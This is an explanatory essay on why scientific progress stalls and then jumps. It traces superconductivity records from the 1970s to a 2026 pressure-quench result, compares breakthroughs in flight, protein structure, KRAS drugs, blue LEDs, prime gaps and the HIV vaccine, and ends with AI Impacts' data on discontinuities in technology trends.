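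$$T_c\propto\lambda^{-1/2}\,e^{-(1+\lambda)/\lambda},$$

which is largest at $\lambda=2$. Beyond that point, the drop in frequency costs more than the stronger coupling gains.

McMillan worked out a maximum Tc for four classes of material: 9.2 K for alloys like lead, 22 K for those like niobium, 28 K for niobium–tin and 40 K for vanadium–silicon. Zheng and Zheng (2020), in *Notes on superconducting hydrides*, note that he did not exclude higher values in other classes. But physicists remembered the result as a more general limit. Forgan (2011), in *Resistance is futile*, for example, describes it as a natural upper limit that superconductors had probably almost reached, and gives it as one reason for his own doubts in 1986.

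Theoretical work had already disproved the limit a decade earlier. *Transition temperature of strong-coupled superconductors reanalyzed* (1975), by Philip Allen and Robert Dynes, showed that McMillan's equation fails at large $\lambda$. There, Tc approaches $0.15\sqrt{\lambda\omega^2}$, with temperature and frequency in the same units. If $\lambda\omega^2$ is fixed, Tc levels off as $\lambda$ grows, rather than peaking at $\lambda=2$. A material with a larger $\lambda\omega^2$ can have a higher Tc.

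Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson had offered a separate argument for a low temperature limit in 1972. They argued that a crystal would become unstable if the attraction its vibrations caused between electrons was stronger than the electrons' repulsion. Critics soon replied that this condition was too strict. A limit of 30 to 40 K nevertheless became a common belief, according to Sadovskii's *Very strong coupling limit of Eliashberg-McMillan theory and the upper limit* (2025).

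Other theorists were proposing far higher temperatures at the same time. Matthias complained that hundreds of papers had predicted superconductivity at up to room temperature and beyond, for example in organic chains and thin films, and that experiments had not confirmed any of them. A physicist in 1975 could have found a theory to support almost any ceiling, or none. The low ceiling probably lasted because it agreed with what experimenters were seeing. It also lasted because many people had left the field. Forgan recalls that one expert called a two-volume survey of 1969 the last nail in the coffin of superconductivity.

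### Two physicists who knew oxides

IBM's laboratory near Zurich had studied insulating oxides for more than twenty years before Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller looked for superconductors among them. In 1978, while a doctoral student, Bednorz had supplied crystals of strontium titanate, an oxide that superconducts at 0.3 K. Adding niobium raised the transition temperature to 1.2 K. Both temperatures were very low, but it was odd that a material with so few mobile electrons superconducted at all. Müller had spent 18 months working on superconductivity at IBM's main laboratory in New York State.

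In *Perovskite-type oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) say that because the record critical temperature had not risen since 1973, people outside the race to raise it naturally thought of giving up on metallic compounds. Their idea of searching for superconductors among oxides still seemed far-fetched, because most oxides barely conduct electricity. According to the University of Zurich, the idea came to Müller at a conference in Sicily, and he and Bednorz kept the project confidential.

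Müller and Bednorz relied on the BCS theory. The oxides that superconducted at 13 K had few electron states at the Fermi surface (a small $N$), so the attraction $V$ had to be large to produce such a high Tc. They hoped to make $V$ larger still by using the Jahn–Teller effect, in which certain metal ions distort the cage of oxygen ions around them because this lowers their energy. An electron moving through such a crystal might drag the distortion along and so interact strongly with the lattice. Ions of nickel, iron and copper can all distort their cages this way.

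In late summer 1983, Bednorz and Müller began with lanthanum nickel oxide, which conducts like a metal. They replaced some of the nickel with aluminium, then some of the lanthanum with yttrium. Both changes made the oxide a poor conductor at low temperatures, and neither made it superconduct. By 1985 they wondered whether they had reached a dead end. They later thought the project had probably survived only because Bednorz, who had been borrowing another group's equipment in the late evening, got time on a new automatic system during normal hours.

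Late that year Bednorz read a paper by three French chemists, Claude Michel, Larbi Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau, about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. They were interested in catalysts and had measured the oxide's conductivity between 300 °C and −100 °C. Bednorz made a series of samples within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and then a holiday kept him from measuring them until mid-January 1986. The resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. By changing the composition and heat treatment, he and Müller raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K within two weeks.

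They were also lucky. The French compound they were trying to make turned out not to superconduct, but their method of preparation instead produced a mixture containing a layered copper oxide that did. Chemists in Bordeaux had studied layered copper oxides in 1973, and a Soviet group had in 1979, but they too were interested in catalysis. Catalysts work at high temperatures, so these chemists had little reason to cool their samples to 30 K. The physicists who routinely cooled materials that far were mostly studying metals.

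Bednorz and Müller put the word "possible" in the title of their first paper because they could not yet test for the Meissner effect. When Forgan's students in Birmingham asked about the paper, he told them he was not convinced, since the lowest resistance in the data might have been that of a good ordinary metal. A larger current did move the drop in resistance to a lower temperature, which Europhysics News called a rather clear signal of superconductivity. Magnetic measurements in September 1986 showed the Meissner effect, but the first audiences remained sceptical.

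### From 35 K to 93 K

Shoji Tanaka's group in Tokyo and Paul Chu's group in Houston confirmed the result by the end of 1986. Chu then squeezed the material at about 10,000 atmospheres, which raised its Tc to nearly 50 K. Putting smaller atoms into a crystal can have a similar effect to squeezing it, so Chu, Maw-Kuen Wu and their colleagues replaced lanthanum with the smaller yttrium and reached 93 K early in 1987. Bednorz and Müller had made the same substitution in their nickel oxide without success. In the copper oxide, it produced a compound with a different crystal structure, which was a better superconductor than Chu's team had reason to expect from imitating pressure. AI Impacts estimates that the jump was equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

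Several laboratories in the United States, the Netherlands, China and Japan worked out the formula of the new compound almost simultaneously. A Dutch group learned from a press announcement that the material was green and deduced from the colour that it contained yttrium. Forgan says that anyone who knew some solid-state chemistry and had a small furnace, or even a pottery kiln, could repeat the work. His group succeeded at the second attempt.

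The ease of this work is the best evidence that physicists were searching in the wrong place during the plateau before 1986. Layered cuprates, helium and the electrical equipment needed to test them were all available in 1973, so a well-informed group could have made the discovery a decade earlier. The shortage of people also mattered, but by Matthias's own estimate, putting more of them to work on niobium compounds would have gained only a few degrees. There is little evidence of hidden progress before the discovery. Two years of work on nickel oxides had not produced a single superconductor, and the highest transition temperature among oxides studied elsewhere had stayed at 13 K since the mid-1970s.

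Chance played a large part in when the breakthrough came, since so much depended on a faulty recipe and a paper about catalysts. Chance also made the breakthrough much harder to forecast than the theory of 1957. Bardeen had been able to list what was missing from an explanation, while at the end of 1985 Bednorz and Müller did not know whether the kind of superconductor they were looking for existed.

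### A superconductor on the shelf

If they had failed, some chemist or physicist would presumably have cooled a cuprate sooner or later, but magnesium diboride shows how long that can take. Chemical suppliers had sold this simple compound for many years before Jun Akimitsu discovered in 2001 that it superconducts at 39 K at ambient pressure. A laboratory that had tested it in 1973 would have beaten that year's record by 16 degrees and broken the supposed 30 K ceiling with a conventional superconductor, one that BCS theory explains.

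Magnesium diboride did not fit Matthias's rules. Its crystals are hexagonal rather than cubic, and it lacks the d-electrons, found in metals such as niobium, that he considered crucial. This is also a clear case of too little effort, though on one cheap measurement rather than on the field as a whole. The discovery did not start a rise in Tc like that of 1987. Physicists have tried and failed to raise the compound's Tc by modifying it, and Forgan thinks it is probably a dead end.

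### Hydrides, where theorists led

Theorists gave experimenters much better guidance on hydrogen-rich compounds. The isotope effect had already shown that lighter atoms raise Tc. A niobium atom is about 93 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, so if the bonds were equally stiff, hydrogen would vibrate nearly ten times as fast. For the same $NV$, its Tc would also be nearly ten times as high.

But hydrogen becomes a metal only at enormous pressure. Müller first learned from two colleagues' calculations on metallic hydrogen that superconductivity near 100 K might be possible. They estimated that it would take a pressure of two to three million atmospheres. He discussed packing hydrogen into strontium titanate instead, but concluded that he could not fit enough in. Neil Ashcroft later proposed using compounds in which a heavier element already holds the hydrogen atoms close together, so less outside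 pressure would be needed.

Theorists could then calculate which hydrides should form and estimate their Tc before anyone made them. Experimenters reported 203 K in sulfur hydride in 2015 and up to 260 K in lanthanum hydride in 2019. Theorists had predicted superconductivity near room temperature in the lanthanum compound two years earlier. Allegations of fraud shook the field in 2023. APS reports that a group of superconductivity experts who do not work on hydrides has since reviewed the evidence for hydride superconductivity as a whole and found it overwhelming.

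Sadovskii treats hydrides as a refutation of the old ceiling because they are conventional superconductors. Their late discovery is better explained by a missing prerequisite than by a search in the wrong place. Theory had shown decades earlier why light atoms were promising, but researchers also needed reliable calculations for real compounds and ways to measure a tiny sample at more than 150 GPa. Once they had both, they succeeded fairly quickly. No hydride has yet come close to these temperatures at ambient pressure, so hydrides did not raise the ambient-pressure record.

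### The second plateau

That record stood at 133 K from 1993 until 2026, more than twice as long as the plateau that Bednorz and Müller ended. Lack of effort cannot explain the delay. William Goddard, a chemist at Caltech, counted more than 100,000 refereed papers on high-temperature superconductors in a statement that R&D World published around 2011. Some researchers also worked on materials other than cuprates, and in 2008 Hideo Hosono's group in Tokyo discovered an iron-based family of superconductors that has reached about 55 K.

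Hg1223, the compound that held the record, superconducts at higher temperatures under pressure, and it reached 164 K at 31 GPa in 1994. Deng, Chu and their colleagues at the University of Houston tried to preserve some of that gain after removing the pressure, much as diamond forms at high pressure and remains diamond without it. The group had previously preserved pressure-induced superconductivity in this way in antimony, iron selenide and a compound of bismuth, antimony and tellurium.

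For the new experiment, Deng and colleagues cut five samples, each about a tenth of a millimetre across, from three crystals of Hg1223. They placed a sample between two diamonds, attached electrical contacts and squeezed it to between 10 and 30 GPa. They measured its resistance while cooling it, to check that Tc had risen above 150 K. In most runs they then cooled it to 4.2 K and released the pressure quickly by loosening the screws of the cell. Finally they warmed the sample and looked for the temperature at which the resistance changed steeply. The first four samples gave these results:

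| Sample | Pressure before release | Temperature at release | Tc under pressure | Tc after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 GPa | 77 K | 152 K | 139 K |
| 1 | 28.4 GPa | 4.2 K | 154 K | 147 K |
| 2 | 10.1 GPa | 4.2 K | 152 K | 147 K |
| 3 | 10.9 GPa | 4.2 K | 154 K | 149 K |
| 4 | 18.9 GPa | 4.2 K | 158 K | 151 K |

Four samples superconducted above 133 K, but only one reached 151 K. A fifth showed a drop in resistance starting at 172 K as it warmed. The drop was absent when the team cooled the sample again, and they have not been able to reproduce it or said what caused it.

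The improvement does not last if the sample gets warm. Sample 3 kept nearly all of its higher Tc for at least three days at 77 K, but warming sample 2 to room temperature reduced its Tc from 147 K to 143 K. The team also took sample 2 out of the cell for a magnetic test, which showed superconductivity in about 78 per cent of its volume, but only below about 140 K. The magnetic evidence therefore supports a new record, but only the resistance measurement supports the full 151 K. As in 1986, the transition moved to lower temperatures when the researchers increased the current, which is expected of a superconductor.

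X-ray measurements on a quenched sample showed the same crystal structure as before, but with blurred diffraction lines. The group suspects that strain or defects from the sudden release of pressure hold the material in its altered state, but has not yet established how. Conover (2026) was right to write "appears" in the title *When the pressure's off, this superconductor appears to break records*, since no other laboratory seems to have reported reproducing the result by October 2026.

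If the result holds, the 18 K gain over 33 years averages about 0.55 K a year, nearly twice the rate before 1973. It would also suggest that researchers spent part of the second plateau searching in the wrong place. Diamond cells and Hg1223 were both available in 1993, and a presentation published by the National Academies describes pressure quenching as an old idea newly applied to superconductors. Matthias had argued in 1971 that future gains would depend on metastable phases, which persist although they are not the material's most stable form. But the Houston group first practised on other materials for years, and earlier attempts with cruder methods might have failed.

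### Still no theory of the cuprates

Physicists still do not know why cuprates superconduct. They quickly established that the electrons form pairs, as in conventional superconductors. The isotope effect, which had pointed Bardeen to phonons in 1950, was less informative for cuprates. Bednorz and Müller reported in 1987 that replacing ordinary oxygen with a heavier isotope had a reduced effect on the transition temperature of the lanthanum compound and hardly any on that of YBCO.

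Experiments around 1993 showed that each electron pair has a quantum state shaped like a four-leaf clover. This shape keeps the two electrons apart, so it suits a material in which electrons strongly repel each other at short range. Forgan says that most theorists now doubt that lattice vibrations are the main cause and suspect some form of magnetic interaction. If so, Bednorz and Müller chose copper oxides for a mostly mistaken reason. Theorists also face the same difficulty as their predecessors before 1957. The energy difference involved is very small, in this case less than a thousandth of the electrons' total energy.

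The dispute extends to the pseudogap, a partial loss of available electron energies that appears in many cuprates above Tc. Some physicists have taken it as a sign that electrons are already pairing there, which would make it a step towards superconductivity. In October 2026, McRae reported new evidence suggesting that the pseudogap and superconductivity compete, in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*.

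The lack of a theory may be the main reason for the second plateau. The success with hydrides shows how much a working theory can help. Yet experimenters raised the cuprate record from 35 K to 133 K without one, so progress didn't require a theory while many simple variations remained to be tried. Its absence probably mattered more after 1993, when those had run out.

The five explanations leave out the possibility that no stable material superconducts much above 133 K at ambient pressure. Thirty-three years of failure to find one are some evidence for this, but in 1985 physicists had similar evidence for a limit near 23 K. A theory of the cuprates would help settle the question, because researchers could then calculate whether better compounds should exist instead of inferring a limit from the ones they have tried.

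## Comparison cases from aviation, biology, medicine, electronics and mathematics

Both stalls in superconductivity occurred in one branch of physics, so they may be due to that field's habits and equipment. The five problems below come from other fields. Capable people worked on each for decades without solving it, and then it was solved within a few years. Researchers have spent about as much time and money on an HIV vaccine as on any of these problems, but they still don't have one.

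### Powered flight

Inventors wanted to build a heavier-than-air machine that could carry a person in powered, controlled flight. George Cayley invented the conventional layout of the aeroplane around 1800, but the problem remained unsolved for about another century. In Germany, Otto Lilienthal learned to fly by gliding and published tables of the lift that curved wings produce before he died in a crash in 1896. Others, such as Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution, relied on power. In 1903 Langley's engine produced about 52 horsepower, while the Wright brothers' engine weighed roughly the same and produced 12. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

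The Wrights began with gliders, and these disappointed them. Their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated, according to NASA. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

$$L=k\,S\,V^2\,C_L,$$

where $S$ is the area of the wing, $V$ is the speed of the air, $C_L$ depends on the wing's shape and angle, and $k$ is a constant for air pressure. The Wrights took $C_L$ from Lilienthal's tables and used the accepted $k$ of 0.005.

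The Wrights first suspected Lilienthal's tables. They mounted a curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel so that the wind pushed them in opposite directions. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at 5° to the wind, but *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901) reports that it took 18°. The brothers then built a wind tunnel from scraps of wood and an old grinder, with balances made of hacksaw blades and wire. They had tested 38 model wings by mid-December and were surprised to find that Lilienthal had been largely right, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The constant $k$ was wrong. John Smeaton had worked it out for windmills, and engineers had used it for nearly 150 years, according to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*. The correct value is about 0.0033, which lowers the predicted lift by a third. The rest of the shortfall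 was largely because the glider's wings had a different shape from those Lilienthal had measured.

Better data gave the Wrights efficient wings and propellers, but the aeronautical engineer Culick considers three-axis control their greatest technical achievement. A pilot has to control pitch, roll and yaw. The Wrights used a movable surface in front for pitch, twisting wings for roll and a rudder for yaw. Their longest flight in 1903 lasted less than a minute, but in 1905 they flew 39 km. The rocket-powered X-1 broke the sound barrier in 1947.

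The lack of a light enough engine explains the stall only until the 1880s. Flight took another twenty years, although Francis Wenham had built a wind tunnel in 1871 and nothing in the Wrights' version was new. Langley failed with a far better engine than the Wrights', which suggests that those who concentrated on power were working on the wrong problem. There were also few of them, and even Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that flight was fifty years away.

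### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen argued in the early 1970s that the sequence of amino acids is enough to fix the shape. A computer should therefore in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence, but nobody could do this reliably for nearly fifty years.

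Progress is unusually easy to follow here because of CASP, a contest that began in 1994 and takes place every two years. Groups predict structures that experimenters have not yet made public, and independent assessors score the results. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{GDT}=\tfrac14\,(P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8),$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true position when the two structures overlap as well as possible. One ångström is a tenth of a nanometre. The best median score was 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, and it then stayed there until 2018, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it by more than 10 per cent that year. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached 92.4, close to the accuracy of experiments. The proteins change from round to round, so small differences mean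 little, but AlphaFold 2 was also far ahead of the others that year. Nearly 100 groups submitted more than 67,000 models, CASP reports. On a ranking that adds up how far each group stood above the average for each protein, AlphaFold 2 scored 244 and the runner-up 91.

Before then, researchers had simulated the forces between atoms, copied the shapes of related proteins, and assembled structures from fragments of known ones. The approach that eventually worked compares versions of the same protein that evolved in many species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so these paired changes give clues about which parts are in contact. On the hardest proteins, the best group got about 27 per cent of such contacts right in 2014, 47 per cent in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2018. AlphaFold 2 went beyond predicting contacts and used a single neural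 network to predict the positions of the atoms from the sequences.

This is the best example of hidden progress among the five cases. Overall scores were flat up to 2016, but the assessors' reports showed that contact predictions were improving quickly. Prerequisites were also missing. The public archive of protein structures grew from about 3,000 entries in 1994 to about 170,000 in 2020, and neural networks of the necessary size became practical only in the 2010s. A group with AlphaFold's design in 2002 would have had too little data to train it.

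In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021), CASP's organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues consider the classical problem solved, at least for single proteins. AlphaFold 2 did not explain how a protein chain folds into its shape, and it was weaker on groups of proteins that bind together and on proteins that switch between shapes. Later programs have improved on some of these limitations.

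### Drugs against KRAS

KRAS is a protein that switches on when it binds a small molecule called GTP, and then signals the cell to grow. Certain mutations leave it on most of the time, which drives many lung, bowel and pancreatic cancers. Researchers identified RAS as the first human cancer gene in 1982, but for three decades nobody found a drug that blocked KRAS itself.

Most drugs fit into a pocket on a protein's surface. The protein KRAS is smooth, and its one obvious pocket holds GTP so tightly that no drug could displace it, as AACR's *Kevan M. Shokat, PhD* explains. Researchers began to call KRAS "undruggable" and instead targeted proteins that it activates, or tried to keep it away from the cell membrane, where it works. The drugs meant to keep it off the membrane blocked an enzyme that attaches a fatty anchor to KRAS, but they failed because another enzyme can attach a similar anchor.

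Kevan Shokat, a chemist at the University of California, San Francisco, chose a mutation called G12C, which puts the amino acid cysteine where KRAS normally has glycine. Cysteine contains sulphur, which can form a permanent bond with a drug. According to UCSF (2021), his student Jon Ostrem used a screening method developed by a colleague, Jim Wells, to find small molecules that attach to this cysteine. Ulf Peters then used X-rays to determine the structure of the protein with a molecule attached, and found a pocket that nobody had seen. Earlier images of KRAS did not show the pocket because it formed when the protein moulded itself around the molecule, according to Falling Walls.

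Shokat's group published this in 2013. Drug companies began to improve the molecules, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Amgen's sotorasib on 28 May 2021. Eight years from a first chemical lead to approval is fast for a cancer drug.

The benefit to patients has been modest. About one in eight people with the most common type of lung cancer have the G12C mutation, and it is rarer in most other cancers. In the trial that led to sotorasib's approval, tumours shrank substantially in 36 per cent of patients, and the response typically lasted about ten months. In a later trial, the median time before the disease got worse or the patient died was 5.6 months with sotorasib and 4.5 months with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. Patients on sotorasib did not live longer overall, though some of those on docetaxel later switched to a KRAS drug, which may hide part of the benefit. The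 FDA has asked for another trial. OncLive's *Next Steps for KRAS Inhibitors Focus on Tackling Resistance* (2022) identifies resistance to the drugs as the next problem.

Chemists looking for a KRAS drug had mostly searched in the wrong place. Neglect is a poor explanation for the delay, because researchers never doubted the gene's importance. Wells and others had published the screening method in 2000, and chemists had known about the G12C mutation since the 1980s, so a group that combined the two could probably have found the drug-binding pocket up to ten years earlier. An outsider reading the published record in 2012 would have found hardly any sign that success was close.

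### The blue LED

A light-emitting diode (LED) produces light where a semiconductor with spare electrons (n-type) meets one with missing electrons, or holes (p-type). When an electron drops into a hole, it gives off light whose colour depends on how much energy the electron loses. Manufacturers sold red and green LEDs by the late 1960s. Blue light requires a larger energy loss, and an efficient blue LED took three more decades. Until then, there was no efficient way to make white light from LEDs.

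Gallium nitride was an early candidate for blue light-emitting diodes, and researchers gave up on it twice, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014). At the end of the 1950s, a group at Philips got it to glow efficiently but could make only a powder of tiny crystals, so the group switched to gallium phosphide. Around 1970, a better technique for growing crystals on sapphire attracted laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe. Their crystals had rough surfaces and metal impurities, and nobody could make p-type material. In 1973, Jacques Pankove, a leader in the field, wrote that the main goals should be unstrained single crystals and a high concentration of the right impurities for p-type material. Most groups stopped working on gallium nitride soon afterwards.

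Isamu Akasaki started working on gallium nitride in 1974 and continued from 1981 at Nagoya University, where Hiroshi Amano joined him. They used a method from the 1970s that grows crystals from metal-containing gases. In 1986, after many attempts, they deposited a 30-nanometre layer of aluminium nitride at 500 °C, heated it to 1,000 °C and grew gallium nitride on top. The thin layer formed small crystals that mostly pointed the same way, and the gallium nitride above them had far fewer defects, which achieved Pankove's first goal.

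They reached the second partly by luck. At the end of the 1980s, they noticed that zinc-doped gallium nitride glowed more brightly under the beam of an electron microscope. Magnesium-doped samples became better p-type material after similar treatment. Shuji Nakamura, at the small chemical company Nichia, worked out that hydrogen had been binding to the magnesium and disabling it, and that the electron beam separated the two. He showed that heating does the same. Pankove and others had already found in the 1980s that hydrogen disables impurities in other semiconductors.

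After that, progress was quick. In 1994, Nakamura's group made a blue LED that emitted 2.7 photons for every 100 electrons, and both groups had blue lasers by 1996. Twenty years later, the best white LEDs turned more than half of their electricity into light, compared with about 4 per cent for an ordinary bulb.

The new growth method was a missing prerequisite until the 1970s, but too little effort explains much of the delay after that. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Physics recognizes research leading to high-brightness blue LEDs* (2014) credits the three with keeping work on gallium nitride alive. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2014* (2014), they built their own equipment, and most of their thousands of experiments failed. An outsider could have checked progress against Pankove's two goals and seen in 1986 that the first had been met, much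 as Bardeen could identify what was missing from superconductivity theory.

### Bounded gaps between primes

Twin primes are prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many such pairs but cannot prove it. An easier goal is to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, however large. Even this is hard, because the average gap between primes near a large number $N$ is about $\log N$, which grows without limit.

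For most of the twentieth century, number theorists tried to prove that infinitely many gaps between consecutive primes are smaller than some fraction of the average gap. *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (Pintz, 2014) traces that fraction from 2/3 in 1926, a result that depended on an unproved hypothesis, to 0.2486 in 1985. It did not fall again until 2005, when Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım proved that it could be made arbitrarily small. Their result still allows these small gaps to grow, but more slowly than the average.

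Their method starts from a pattern of $k$ numbers, $h_1<\dots<h_k$, and looks for primes among $n+h_1,\dots,n+h_k$. The pattern must not rule out primes in advance. For example, (0, 2, 6) is acceptable but (0, 2, 4) is not, because one of $n$, $n+2$ and $n+4$ is always divisible by 3. They gave each $n$ a weight $w(n)\ge 0$, designed to favour values likely to produce primes, and considered the sum

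$$S=\sum_{x<n\le 2x} w(n)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1_P(n+h_i)-1\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1_P$ is 1 for a prime and 0 otherwise. If $S$ is positive, the bracket must be positive for at least one $n$, so the shifted pattern contains at least two primes. These are no further apart than $h_k-h_1$. If this works for arbitrarily large $x$, the gap is bounded.

Calculating $S$ requires knowing how evenly primes spread over the possible remainders after division. When primes are divided by 10, for example, about a quarter leave each of the remainders 1, 3, 7 and 9. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım could prove bounded gaps if primes up to $x$ spread evenly, on average, for divisors up to $x^\theta$ for some $\theta$ greater than 1/2. They fell just short, because the theorem that Enrico Bombieri and Askold Vinogradov proved in 1965 covers $\theta$ only up to 1/2.

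In 2006 Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz showed that an even spread for divisors with only small prime factors would be enough. Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved such a spread in 2013 with $\theta=\frac12+\frac1{584}$. He used a pattern of 3.5 million numbers and got a bound of 70 million. Pintz complains that Zhang did not credit the 2006 paper, and says Zhang replied that he had not read it.

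Zhang had not tried to make the bound small. Within a week, someone lowered it to 63 million by replacing one crude estimate. Terence Tao and others then organised a public collaboration on blogs and a wiki, which they describe in Polymath (2014), *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*. They split into five groups, each working on a different part of the proof, and each group passed its improvements to the next "like a factory production line". In about three months they reduced the bound to 4,680.

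As they were writing this up, James Maynard reached 600 with a new choice of weights, which Tao had found independently. The collaboration combined the new method with its own work and got to 246 in another eight months, using a pattern of 50 numbers. The bound then stayed at 246 for twelve years. Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes* by combining Maynard's approach with Zhang's. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) lists several other preprints that claim further improvements. The manuscript *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026) names the AI model GPT-6 Astra as its author. None of these results brings the twin prime conjecture much closer. Even with strong unproved assumptions, the method cannot get below 6.

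Maynard's method does not need the step past $\theta=1/2$, which looks like the missing prerequisite in Zhang's proof. It works for any positive $\theta$, so the 1965 theorem is more than enough. Number theorists who tried to get past 1/2 after 2005 were therefore attempting something harder than they needed to. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls Maynard's proof much simpler than Zhang's, and Pintz adds that it resembles an early attempt by Goldston and Yıldırım. There was also hidden progress before 2013. No fixed bound existed, but bounds expressed as a fraction of the average gap had been falling since 1926.

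### An HIV vaccine

Scientists identified HIV in 1983, a year after the first human cancer gene. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. As of October 2026, no HIV vaccine has been licensed.

Researchers have run about ten large trials to see whether a vaccine prevents HIV infection. The first candidates used a protein from the virus's surface and had failed by 2003. In 2007 a vaccine meant to stimulate T cells, which kill infected cells, also failed, and in some groups of men, those given the vaccine had more infections than those given placebo. In a trial of 16,000 people in Thailand, reported in 2009, the vaccinated group had 31 per cent fewer infections than the placebo group. Researchers adapted that vaccine for South Africa and tested it on 5,400 people, but stopped in 2020 after 129 infections in the vaccine group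 and 123 in the placebo group. Two trials of another vaccine design failed in 2021 and 2023.

HIV is hard to vaccinate against because it mutates quickly, sugars shield most of its surface, and it inserts itself into a person's DNA within days. Vaccine designers usually imitate the immune response of people who recover from a disease, but almost nobody recovers from HIV. After years of infection, some people make antibodies that block many strains, and researchers are now trying to guide the immune system towards such antibodies with a series of different injections. In a small trial published in 2022, the first injection activated the right kind of immune cell in 35 of 36 people, but several harder steps remain. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health decided not to renew two large research programmes on this approach. Lenacapavir, a drug that prevents infection with two injections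 a year, has also made a vaccine less urgent.

A drug against KRAS came before an HIV vaccine, though a sensible person in 2012 would probably have predicted the opposite. At the time, HIV vaccine research had a partly successful trial, a growing collection of promising antibodies and more public money, while KRAS had a reputation for being impossible to target.

The time needed to test an idea differed between these problems, and that difference was visible beforehand. The Wrights tested 38 wings in about two months, and a chemist can find out within days whether a molecule sticks to KRAS. A vaccine trial needs thousands of volunteers and takes several years, so researchers get few chances to learn from failure. Slow trials may help explain why the search for this vaccine has stalled for so long, though a single unsolved problem is weak evidence for that.

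### The cases against the explanations

The table leaves out chance, since no single case can confirm it.

| Problem | Missing prerequisite | Search in the wrong place | Too little effort | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Strong until the 1880s | Strong afterwards | Partial | Partial: gliders improved |
| Protein structure | Strong: data and neural networks | Weak | Weak | Strong |
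| KRAS drugs | Partial: screening method from 2000 | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Blue LED | Strong until the 1970s | Partial | Strong afterwards | Partial: crystals improved from 1986 |
| Bounded prime gaps | Partial: the 2005 method | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| HIV vaccine | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |

The last row is vague because nobody knows how that case will turn out. In 2012, the row for KRAS would have been about as vague. We can say that chemists were searching in the wrong place only because Shokat later found the right one. Similarly, the groups that left gallium nitride look impatient because Akasaki and Nakamura succeeded with it. If another material had succeeded instead, Akasaki and Nakamura would look stubborn for continuing to work on gallium nitride.

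All five solved problems are also famous. A sample that included forgotten problems might contain many more cases of neglect, and many in which the goal was impossible.

Work on prime gaps allows a rare check on hindsight because a second solution followed the first within months. In the summer of 2013, a historian would have had good reason to say that number theorists had been waiting for a way past $\theta=1/2$. By November, Maynard had shown that the problem could be solved without one. Most problems get only one solution before people move on, so a mistaken account of what was missing can survive for a long time.

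## Trend data: how often technologies jump

Every solved problem in the earlier sections ended in a breakthrough, so those cases cannot show how often breakthroughs interrupt ordinary progress. To estimate that, AI Impacts collected past performance figures for many technologies, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance by a sudden leap. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers trends in 21 areas. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The results fit 38, since 20 trends had a jump of some kind, which is 53 per cent of 38 but 54 per cent of 37.

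### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a jump in a trend, measured in the years of progress at the earlier rate that it was worth. Suppose a record rises from $m_0$ in year $t_0$ to $m_1$ in year $t_1$, and had been rising by $r$ a year before that. The size of the jump in years is

$$D=\frac{m_1-m_0}{r}-(t_1-t_0).$$

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with logarithms.

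A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of 100 years or more is large. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. A large jump in a noisy or patchy record may therefore not be robust.

Because the formula subtracts the waiting time, the end of a stall does not necessarily count as a jump. If a record stands still for a century and then rises at once to the level the earlier trend predicted, $D$ is zero. The superconductor of 1986 beat the old record by about 12 K, equal to 39 years of progress at the earlier pace. But 13 years had already passed without progress, so AI Impacts counts a jump of 26 years, which it does not consider robust.

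### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts found ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
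| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing, for weapons | About 500 |
| YBCO superconductor | 1987 | Critical temperature | 140 |

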